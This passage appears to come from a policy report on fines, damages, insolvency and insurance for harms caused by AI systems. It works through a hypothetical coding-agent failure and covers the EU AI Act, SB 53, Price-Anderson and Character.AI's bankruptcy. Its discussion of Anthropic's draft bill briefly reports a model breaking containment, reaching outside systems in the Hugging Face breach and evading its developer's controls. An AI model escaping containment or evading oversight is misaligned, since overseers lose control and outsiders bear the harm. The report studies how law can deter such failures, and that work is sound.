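Proving thousands of business losses to that standard could take longer than proving the crime. Judges may refuse to use section 3571(d) if it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing, which makes widely spread losses easier to leave out of the fine. Justice Department (2024) guidance for tax prosecutors repeats this exception. A Texas judge relied on the exception in a pollution case against the oil refiner CITGO, and later fined the company about $2m.

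Prosecutors can avoid this work by basing the fine on the offender's gain. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6m, the amount it had saved by not having to train airline pilots in simulators. A federal judge found in 2022 that the passengers would not have died without the fraud, and in 2024 their families asked for a fine of up to $24.78bn based on the loss. Prosecutors continued to base the fine on the gain, and the case ended in 2025 without a jury considering the loss.

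If prosecutors treated the update failure the same way, and the developer had saved $1.5m by skipping tests, the maximum fine based on gain would be $3m. A company that expects to pay twice its gain if caught still profits on average if its chance of being caught is below 50%.

Judges also consult the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which have their own limit on remote harm. For fraud and similar crimes, the Guidelines count the loss the offender intended or the actual loss, whichever is greater. Actual loss means the "reasonably foreseeable pecuniary harm" that resulted from the offence. This test resembles the one in *The Wagon Mound*, but without the economic-loss rule. An appeals court had cast doubt on counting intended loss because the intended-loss rule appeared only in the commentary, so in November 2024 the Sentencing Commission moved it into the Guidelines themselves.

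The rule for hacking offences is wider and counts repair costs and revenue lost through interrupted service as actual loss, even if nobody could have foreseen them. A criminal who deliberately shut down the 10,000 firms would answer for losses that a careless developer could argue were too remote.

For companies, the Guidelines start from a base fine, which is the highest of the gain, the loss, or an amount from a table. The loss counts only to the extent that the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If the developer lied about its tests but caused the outage through mere carelessness, the $7.7bn might be excluded from that comparison. The foreseeable loss would still affect the table amount, which was at most $150m in the 2025 edition. Without aggravating or mitigating facts, the Guidelines recommend a fine of one to two times the base, which would be $150m to $300m,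 or $7.7bn to $15.4bn if the loss counts.

### One offender among thousands

Criminal courts can also order an offender to pay restitution to the victim. *Paroline v. United States* (2014) is the Supreme Court's main attempt to decide how much one person owes for harm that thousands of people caused together. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child abuse, two of which showed the same girl. As an adult, she asked for nearly $3.4m for lost income and treatment, because she knew that strangers around the world were still viewing the images.

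Like the factories on the polluted river, Paroline was not a but-for cause of the harm, since the victim's losses would have been almost the same without him. The Court still required him to pay something, because every other offender could make the same argument. Five justices held that the amount should reflect his relative role in causing her losses and be neither severe nor token. Judges could consider how many offenders had contributed to those losses and whether the defendant had copied or distributed the images.

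Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the statute gave judges no way to calculate such a share, so the victim should receive nothing until Congress changed the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the whole sum. Congress kept the majority's approach in 2018 but set a minimum of $3,000 per offender. If each paid the minimum, the victim would need payments from more than 1,100 offenders to recover $3.4m.

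Roberts was right that "relative role" is hardly a formula. It gives no figure like Lliuya's 0.38%, which was based on a measured quantity of gas. But a rough share is better than nothing when every contributor is a wrongdoer. Rough shares would suit a prosecution of people who deliberately used AI models to flood a public service with fake complaints. They suit the models' developers less well, because most developers would have committed no crime.

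### Fines tied to a quantity

The Clean Water Act bases civil penalties for oil spills on the number of barrels spilled, so courts don't have to add up the losses. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Judges set the penalty, up to that maximum, by weighing factors listed in the Act, including the seriousness of the violation, the offender's culpability, its efforts to limit the damage and other penalties for the same incident.

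BP and the government still disputed how much oil had reached the Gulf. The government estimated 4.19 million barrels and BP estimated 2.45 million. In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier, who had already found BP grossly negligent, put the figure at 3.19 million. BP's maximum penalty was therefore $13.7bn, and the parties settled for $5.5bn.

The ruling on Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, shows how much the judge's discretion matters. Barbier did not blame Anadarko for the spill, but the Act makes owners liable even without fault. The penalty could have reached $3.5bn, at $1,100 a barrel. He ordered Anadarko to pay $159.5m, or $50 a barrel, balancing its lack of culpability against the seriousness of the spill.

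Under this design, remote harm affects the fine only through the judge's view of seriousness. Nobody has to trace oil to a particular fisherman's lost income. A similar law for software could set a maximum fine per crashed computer. At $1,100 each, the maximum for the 8.5 million machines in the CrowdStrike outage would have been $9.4bn, without any inquiry into Delta's flights. But a hospital's computer and an advertising screen would count the same, so a judge would need wide discretion to adjust the fine.

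### Fines tied to the risk

English judges sentence companies for health and safety offences under a guideline that took effect in 2016. The guideline does not require actual harm because "the offence is in creating a risk of harm." The underlying statute also protects people who don't work for the company, so it could in principle cover patients who depend on a supplier's software.

The judge first decides how blameworthy the company was, from low to very high, and then places the offence in one of four harm categories, where 1 is the worst, by combining the likelihood of harm with the most serious harm risked.

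| Likelihood of harm | Death or lifelong dependence on care | Lasting impairment or illness | Lesser harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An offence can also move up a category, or towards the top of its range, if it exposed several people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm. The judge then looks up a starting point for the fine, which depends on turnover. For a company with a turnover of at least £50m and high culpability, the starting points are £2.4m, £1.1m, £540,000 and £240,000 for categories 1 to 4. At very high culpability, category 1 starts at £4m and the range reaches £10m.

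Suppose the developer let its agent ship updates to hospitals with no check. A judge might find a medium likelihood of death, which puts the offence in category 2. Thousands of patients faced the risk and at least eight died, so she could move the offence to category 1 and start the fine at £2.4m for high culpability. She could then go well above the printed range, because the developer's turnover is about 150 times the £50m threshold and the fine must have a real economic impact on the company.

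If every patient had survived, the judge would still have started from category 2 and could have moved up because of the number of people exposed. This design is therefore much better than damages at penalizing dangerous failures that happen to do no harm. Proof is also easier, because she needs to know only that the failure endangered patients, not which of the 192 unexplained deaths it caused.

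The grid leaves out the $7.7bn of financial losses, however, because it covers only injury and illness. Its highest category is death, so a failure that could kill one patient falls in the same left-hand column as one that could kill a million, and only the adjustment for the number of people exposed distinguishes them. A legislator who wanted the grid to cover catastrophes would need to add columns for larger numbers of deaths, with starting points that rise in proportion.

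### Turnover and flat maximums in AI laws

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35m, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to 3% or €15m. When setting a fine, national authorities must consider the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, along with the company's size, fault, gains and efforts to reduce the harm.

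Article 101 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has been able to use it since August 2026. The maximum fine is again 3% or €15m, which for the developer means $300m regardless of the losses it caused. But the Commission is only required to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality and the company's commitments, and Article 101 does not mention victims or damage. The Commission could treat widespread harm as part of gravity, but the law gives the losses of 3 million people no definite weight.

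The main American state laws use flat amounts instead. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows fines of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity. A large developer violates the act if it fails to publish required documents, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. If the framework promised human review of every update and the developer skipped it, the fine could be $1m. A developer that had promised less would not have committed a violation, so the rule rewards vagueness, as one of Ramakrishnan's definitions of a malfunction does.

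New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. In the version that legislators first passed, the maximums were $10m and $30m. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses.

Some federal proposals would set penalties by the day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the state laws with a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have allowed penalties of up to $1m a day. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would allow up to $1m per violation per day, and the US attorney general could enforce it together with participating state attorneys general (Rep. Trahan's office (2026)). A single violation lasting a year could therefore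 cost $365m, more than the developer's maximum under Article 101.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an emergency order to slow or stop a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The larger fine would be nearly three-quarters of the developer's average daily turnover. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with a minimum fine of $1m a day and says this would hurt even the largest AI companies. That seems too confident, since a full year of minimum fines would total less than 0.2% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

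An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500m of computing to train, the maximum would have been $50m for a first violation. Training cost is easy to audit, but it is a poor measure of harm because a cheap model can be more dangerous than an expensive one. The bill also covered liability for "critical harms" that a model caused or materially enabled, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among the reasons the bill was controversial.

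### The threshold of 50 people or $1bn

SB 1047 defined critical harms as mass casualties, at least $500m of damage, or comparably grave harms. SB 53's threshold, described earlier, is 50 people or $1bn, and only damage to or loss of property counts towards the $1bn. New York's legislators first chose 100 people, then adopted California's figure of 50. These thresholds mostly determine which risks developers must assess and report, and they do not set the size of a fine.

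The threshold's two parts, casualties and dollars, are roughly consistent for deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.7m per life, 50 deaths are valued at $685m, and $1bn corresponds to 73 deaths. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, which makes the casualty part much easier to reach.

The update failure would probably fall below California's threshold. It caused $7.7bn of losses, but only $0.2bn of that was damaged data and equipment, and a court may not treat lost profits as lost property. The 40 extra deaths are also fewer than 50, although the true number could be as high as 65, and serious injuries might bring the total above 50. Even then, an honest coding mistake would not count, because California's law covers only help with weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape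 from control.

Anthropic used the threshold differently in its draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above much the same threshold, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and no other federal body could suspend the model.

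Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could not stop a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold figures from California law and that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" or remove the government's other tools. He accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

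His point about liability is sound because, he says, the draft preserves state common law, under which victims bring negligence claims. But the other tools are more limited than his answer suggests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk and displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic later said it would revise its wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

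Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the intrusion into Hugging Face shows the threshold is too high. He says the intrusion fell far below it and would not have triggered anything, though any reasonable person would want the company to report it. The example counts against thresholds for reporting, but less against this draft, which Cimino says requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Blocking a model depends on the harm it threatens, so an intrusion that did little damage could still be evidence of a risk above $1bn.

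Proving that risk would be the main difficulty. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge might well rule that the update failure's 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is not imminent, though a test that multiplied the probability of harm by its size would cover it.

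A demanding test is defensible when the government wants to stop a model. In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that weaker emergency powers might make sense to somebody who doubts that the executive branch will use them responsibly. That reason does not apply to reporting or fines, where a mistake does much less harm and a company can appeal.

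A narrow definition can also exclude the event that prompted it. Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

### Which sums would change a decision

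Suppose a rule requires the developer to have a person review every update. Without review, the update failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, and review would halve that chance. Counting $7.7bn of financial losses, $240m for 40 deaths and $1bn for the small chance of catastrophe, review would prevent about $45m of expected harm a year. Suppose also that nobody discovers a missing review until an update fails, and that the court or regulator then imposes the maximum fine. A developer that skips review expects to pay 1% of that fine each year.

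The table excludes damages. It assumes that the failure crashed a million computers, that the model took $500m of computing to train, and that £10m is worth about $13m.

| Basis of the fine | Maximum | Expected fine per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the loss | $15.4bn, of which the developer can pay $5bn | $50m |
| $1,100 per crashed computer | $1.1bn | $11m |
| Top of the UK range for large companies | $13m, or more for a very large one | $130,000 |
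| 3% of turnover (Article 101) | $300m | $3m |
| $1m a day for a year (FRONTIER Act) | $365m | $3.7m |
| 10% of computing cost (SB 1047) | $50m | $500,000 |
| SB 53 | $1m | $10,000 |

If review costs $1.5m a year, the fines based on loss, crashed computers, turnover and days would each lead the developer to pay for it. If review costs $20m, which is less than half of what it saves, only the fine based on loss would. The fine under SB 53 would not change either decision. The SB 53 maximum would rise to $10bn if a court counted each of the 10,000 client firms as a separate violation, but the wording gives little support for that, since the violation is the developer's failure to follow its own framework.

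The result changes if inspectors look for missing reviews. If an inspector has a 20% chance each year of finding the breach, the developer would face an expected fine of $60m under Article 101, enough to make it pay for the expensive review. The expected fine would be about $2.6m at the top of the UK range, enough for the cheap review, and only $200,000 under SB 53. A modest fine for creating a risk can therefore influence a company more than a much larger fine that it expects to pay only after a disaster.

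The quality of inspections therefore matters as much as the percentage. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. If this competition cut the chance of discovery from 20% to 2%, the expected fine under Article 101 would fall from $60m to $6m, and the developer would again skip the $20m review. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be licensed, but Congress had passed neither proposal by late November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

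## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Suppose a legislature lifted the bar on recovering purely financial losses and made the developer in the update failure strictly liable for all $7.7bn of them. The developer has only $5bn in assets and insurance, so it could pay about 65 cents on the dollar. The victims would bear the other $2.7bn, and the developer would know this when it decided how carefully to test its agent.

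Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how that knowledge affects care. Society still wants the level of care that minimises x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y cannot lose more than y, so when y is smaller than h it minimises

x + p(x)y

A developer with only $5bn to lose treats a $7.7bn loss as it would a $5bn loss. Suppose a precaution costing $12m a year cuts the yearly chance of the update failure from 1% to 0.8%. It prevents $15.4m of expected harm a year (0.2% of $7.7bn), so it is worth its cost. But it saves the developer only $10m (0.2% of $5bn), so the developer skips it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $6bn to lose.

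The shortfall can also lead the developer to run an agent that should not run. Suppose the agent earns $60m a year and customers gain no more than they pay. Even with the precaution, the agent costs society $73.6m a year ($12m for the precaution and $61.6m of expected harm), so it should not run. The developer runs it anyway, without the precaution, because it expects to pay $50m and keep $10m.

### Why strict liability does not solve the problem

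Strict liability increases what a developer owes, but the developer still cannot pay more than it has. Negligence can give it a stronger incentive to take precautions, as in the earlier example of the tests, if courts hold a careless developer liable for all the harm from a failure. The developer then spends $12m to avoid an expected bill of $50m, and the precaution is worthwhile for a company with only $1.2bn of assets, instead of $6bn under strict liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for harms larger than a company's assets. But negligence would not stop the $60m agent, because a careful developer would keep $48m a year while its victims bore all the harm.

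Later economists doubt that negligence always has this advantage. Shavell's model treats care as effort, whereas AI companies mostly pay for care with money. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that victims can't later collect money spent on precautions, so they in effect pay part of the cost. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence does. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, negligence can be worse than strict liability, equal to it, or better. These corrections matter little for rare disasters. In the example, victims would lose the $12m only in the 0.8% of years when the failure happens, an average subsidy of $96,000 a year.

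### Limited liability and the order of payment

Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A person who put $10m into the developer and has since received $50m in dividends usually keeps the dividends, even if the company cannot pay its victims. Founders and employees, however, are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against the chatbot company Character.AI names the company's two founders as defendants.

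A company can exploit this protection by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for long-term harm grew. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas made oil and gas producers insure against environmental costs, many of the smallest producers, which had particularly poor environmental records, left the business.

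Victims also rank behind some other creditors in a US bankruptcy. Secured lenders take their collateral first, and then the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes are paid. Ordinary creditors, including people with tort claims, share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If lenders held $2bn of security over the developer's data centres, the victims of the update failure would share $3bn and receive at most 39 cents on the dollar. Unlike a bank, which can demand security before it lends, a hospital patient never had the chance to bargain. When a company is liquidated, fines rank below the victims' claims, so the $15.4bn maximum fine would bring the government nothing.

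### Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. Mint reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m each. Several US states and foreign regulators were pursuing it, and it still faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. The company hoped to resolve all these claims together in the bankruptcy.

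Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's failure. The company spent $56.1m on computing between January and August 2026, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. That is about $7m a month, while its revenue peaked at $5.3m a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business as unsustainable in its filings, even without legal costs. It had also lost its founders in 2024, when Google licensed its technology and rehired them.

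The case is therefore poor evidence that liability bankrupts AI companies, and better evidence that an AI company can become judgment-proof for ordinary commercial reasons. Character.AI was losing $8m to $9m a month, and as a company's assets shrink, the threat of damages weakens. Character.AI did restrict minors' conversations with its chatbots before it failed, but by then it was under heavy pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

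The sale of Character.AI's assets shows what is left for claimants. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the bid was worth about $32m, including $24.7m in cash. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology, along with some of Character.AI's own legal claims, for $20m. The judge had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, but neither sale was final on 3 December, when state attorneys general asked for a week's delay, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

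Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as US bankruptcy law allows. The new owner would then run the app without taking on the old lawsuits, and injured users would have to claim against the money from the sales. The two cash payments total $44.7m, which would cover about seven awards the size of the $6m Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, but any creditors with higher priority would be paid first. The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could easily pay.

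Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180m over three years, nine times the price of the licence. Representatives of 41 states argued that the hiring had made it harder for other buyers to compete, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. Creditors can take a bankrupt company's servers and software but not its engineers, who may be worth more.

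### Paying victims in shares

Clearview AI could not afford to pay the people who sued it, so it settled by giving them a stake in the company. It had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a facial recognition service, which it sold to the police, and people in the photographs sued under laws including Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake, worth about $52m at the $225m valuation the parties used. Members collect if Clearview is sold or goes public, or the class can instead take 17% of its revenue for a limited period.

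More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, partly because it did not stop Clearview from collecting images of faces. The class also now profits if Clearview does well. Weinrib might find that an odd way to repair a wrong, but the alternative was probably a bankruptcy that paid much less. The class's stake also includes a share of Clearview's future profits, which an ordinary damages award would not include.

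### Whether a high valuation is enough

Investors value the largest AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the cash they hold. In Shavell's model, y is everything the owners can lose, so it includes this value. If the developer in the update failure had shares worth $200bn, it could cover the missing $2.7bn by handing over less than 2% of them. Its owners would bear the full loss, so it would buy the $12m precaution.

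However, a valuation is a forecast of future profits, and a disaster would lower it. Investors valued Character.AI at $1bn in 2023, over 20 times what the winning bidders offered in cash three years later. If customers deserted the developer after a failure, or a government ordered it to withdraw its model, most of the $200bn might vanish before any victim could claim it. The owners would still have a strong reason to prevent the failure, since they would lose the money even though the victims would not receive it.

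A high valuation is also less effective at motivating developers to prevent the largest harms. The emergency switch described earlier costs $2m a year and halves only the 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the $1tn catastrophe. A developer with $5bn gains nothing from it, because the ordinary losses of $7.7bn would already have ruined the company. A developer worth $200bn would have about $192bn left to lose, so the switch would save it roughly $1m a year, too little to justify buying one. The switch pays for itself only if the developer is worth more than about $400bn.

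So if a company's valuation holds up, the company can have adequate incentives to prevent failures that cost tens of billions of dollars, but not one that costs a trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that being judgment-proof matters for well-funded companies only in large catastrophes. He adds that a race for market share and overconfident founders can lead AI companies to take too little care anyway.

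### What insurance adds

An insurer can pay for harm that the developer cannot. The developer also has to pay a premium every year, even if a later disaster would bankrupt it. The table assumes that an insurer covers the whole $7.7bn and charges exactly the expected loss, and that the $5bn is the developer's own money. Costs are yearly and include the $12m for the precaution where the developer takes it.

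| Situation | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $77m | $73.6m | It should |
| Strict liability, no insurance | $50m | $52m | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | $50m | $12m | Yes |
| Strict liability, full insurance, insurer can check | $77m | $73.6m | Yes |
| Strict liability, full insurance, insurer can't check | $77m | $89m | No |

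If the insurer can check the precaution and lower the premium, the developer faces the same costs as society and makes the right choice. If it can't, the premium stays at $77m whatever the developer does, and insurance makes matters worse by removing even the $10m that an uninsured developer saves by taking the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell expects insurers to do well when they can inspect a physical safety device, and badly when safety depends on behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An insurer could easily confirm that a developer has an emergency switch, but it would struggle to find out whether managers overrule the safety team before a launch.

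According to Trout, insurers can limit moral hazard with deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, safety conditions in the policy, and refusal to pay when a customer breaks those conditions. Insurers sometimes fund research too. American car insurers, for example, jointly pay for an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

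The table also shows why a developer might not buy full cover. Staying uninsured costs it $50m a year, compared with $73.6m with full cover, because about a third of the premium pays for losses the developer could not have paid itself. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a cautious one buys it only if its assets are large enough. This is why there is interest in compulsory insurance, which Shavell (2005) analysed alongside minimum asset requirements.

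Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers can do the most good in large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already press companies to make safe products. His example of a large accident that harms customers is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. But in the update failure, most of the financial losses fall on people who were never customers and cannot press anyone for safer products, so insurers could do more good in such cases than his classification suggests. He doubts that useful insurance for catastrophes will appear unless governments intervene. He prefers a specialised insurer that covers a few large developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

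### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $170,000. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs about $22m to be safe. If all the firms depend on the same coding agent and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1.7bn in the other. The average is $17m a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must keep $1.7bn ready. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the premium has to be about 11 times the expected loss.

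The market for AI models is concentrated enough that harm could realistically exceed what a company can pay. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

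Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But the broker Aon put reinsurers' total capital at about $715bn at the end of 2024, and that money also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and plane crashes. A $1tn AI catastrophe is therefore an uninsurable risk, one too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Most existing insurance for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues explain that it comes mostly from cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers have not charged for the risk. They call this silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous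 agents.

Insurers have started to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause, for some professional and directors' policies, that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude risks that are uninsurable for now, such as losses that begin with a fault at the provider of the underlying model. Such a clause could exclude the update failure.

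Excluding AI from a policy is prudent for an insurer, but it leaves victims worse off. If half of the developer's $5bn were insurance and the policy excluded AI, the victims would share $2.5bn and receive 32 cents on the dollar. Exclusions matter more for smaller companies that build products on someone else's model, because insurance may be most of what they have to pay victims with.

Some insurers now sell AI-specific policies, but the amounts are small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for AI risks, and that one person familiar with the matter thought the figure was much lower. Even $300m would pay for less than 4% of the financial losses from the update failure. Trout and colleagues think a single company could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. Trout's employer would gain from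 such a market, though their report also has contributors from AI developers, universities and established insurers.

### What cyber insurers have achieved

Insurance against hacking is the closest existing market, and its record is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use that record in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that AI insurers should not be expected to do much for safety. They and Daniel Woods had earlier interviewed people across the industry about what happens after a breach. Insurers often send the victim to a lawyer, who hires the investigators so that their findings stay confidential in court. To avoid creating evidence, the lawyer may then tell the investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements. This limits the insurer's payout, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

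Competition makes this worse. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, failing to coordinate, and encouraging box-ticking that does more to protect companies from lawsuits than to prevent accidents. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to one that demands less.

AI agents are in one way easier to assess than a company's network security, because an insurer can give an agent the same job a thousand times before selling the policy and count the faults. Trout and colleagues recommend setting premiums partly by such tests, since past claims will be a poor guide to the risks of new models. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so an insurer that tests once a year would spend most of the year covering agents it had never tested.

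## Liability caps, compulsory insurance and shared funds

In the 1950s American electricity companies wanted to build nuclear reactors, but an accident could have cost far more than they owned, and insurers offered only $60m of cover for each reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners buy the available insurance, added $500m of public money, and capped liability at the combined $560m. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, although the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

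### The Price-Anderson Act

The Act now relies mostly on the industry's own money. The operator of each large reactor site must buy $500m of liability insurance, the most that the insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, so a company in Arizona might pay for an accident in Pennsylvania. They pay a retrospective premium, charged only after an accident, of up to $158m for each reactor, in instalments of at most about $25m a year. A 5% surcharge can cover legal costs. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to nearly $16bn. Trout and colleagues give about $13bn, which matches the lower premiums that applied before an inflation adjustment in 2023.

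The two layers together provide a little over $16bn, which is the cap on the operator's liability, however careless it was. If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly, and the President must propose a plan. Congress could still vote less than the victims lost, or charge the industry more. To stop early claimants from using up the money, payments can't exceed 15% of the cap without court approval.

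The operator's cover also protects anyone else who is legally liable for the accident. If a faulty valve caused a leak, a victim could sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the industry's premiums would pay. Lawyers call this channelling. Most other countries with nuclear power go further and allow victims to sue only the operator.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares a serious accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can't argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. It also can't argue that she sued too late if she sued within three years of discovering her injury. Liability is then strict in practice, but the victim must still prove that the accident caused her loss, and state law decides which losses count.

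The NRC declined to make that declaration after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a Pennsylvania reactor partly melted but released little radiation. Insurers began paying evacuated families within days and eventually spent about $71m on claims and legal costs. No accident has yet drawn on the second layer.

### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan does not cap nuclear operators' liability. Its 1961 law makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable for all damage, and requires ¥120bn (about $0.8bn) of financial security for a large plant. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the government declined to apply an exemption for exceptionally severe natural disasters. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60bn) in compensation, of which the compulsory security covered about 1%.

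TEPCO could not have paid this from its own funds. In 2011 the government created a public body that gives TEPCO money raised through government bonds, and TEPCO and the other nuclear companies repay it through yearly contributions. The state also took control of TEPCO in 2012 by buying ¥1 trillion of its shares. Unlimited liability worked in Japan only because the state financed TEPCO, but victims received about four times what the American cap would have guaranteed.

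Japan's official guidelines also allow claims for sales lost because the public feared contamination, if an ordinary person could reasonably have had that fear. A peach farmer whose fruit passed every radiation test could therefore recover the fall in its price, a loss that most American and English courts would refuse to consider. A similar rule for AI might cover a hospital that never received the faulty update but lost patients who were afraid of its computers.

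### Oil tankers, vaccines and 11 September

Under the international oil conventions, a tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size and reaches about $120m. A fund paid for by companies that import oil raises the total to about $280m, and a second fund raises it to about $1bn in countries that have joined it. (The tests for lost income described earlier decide which claims these funds accept.)

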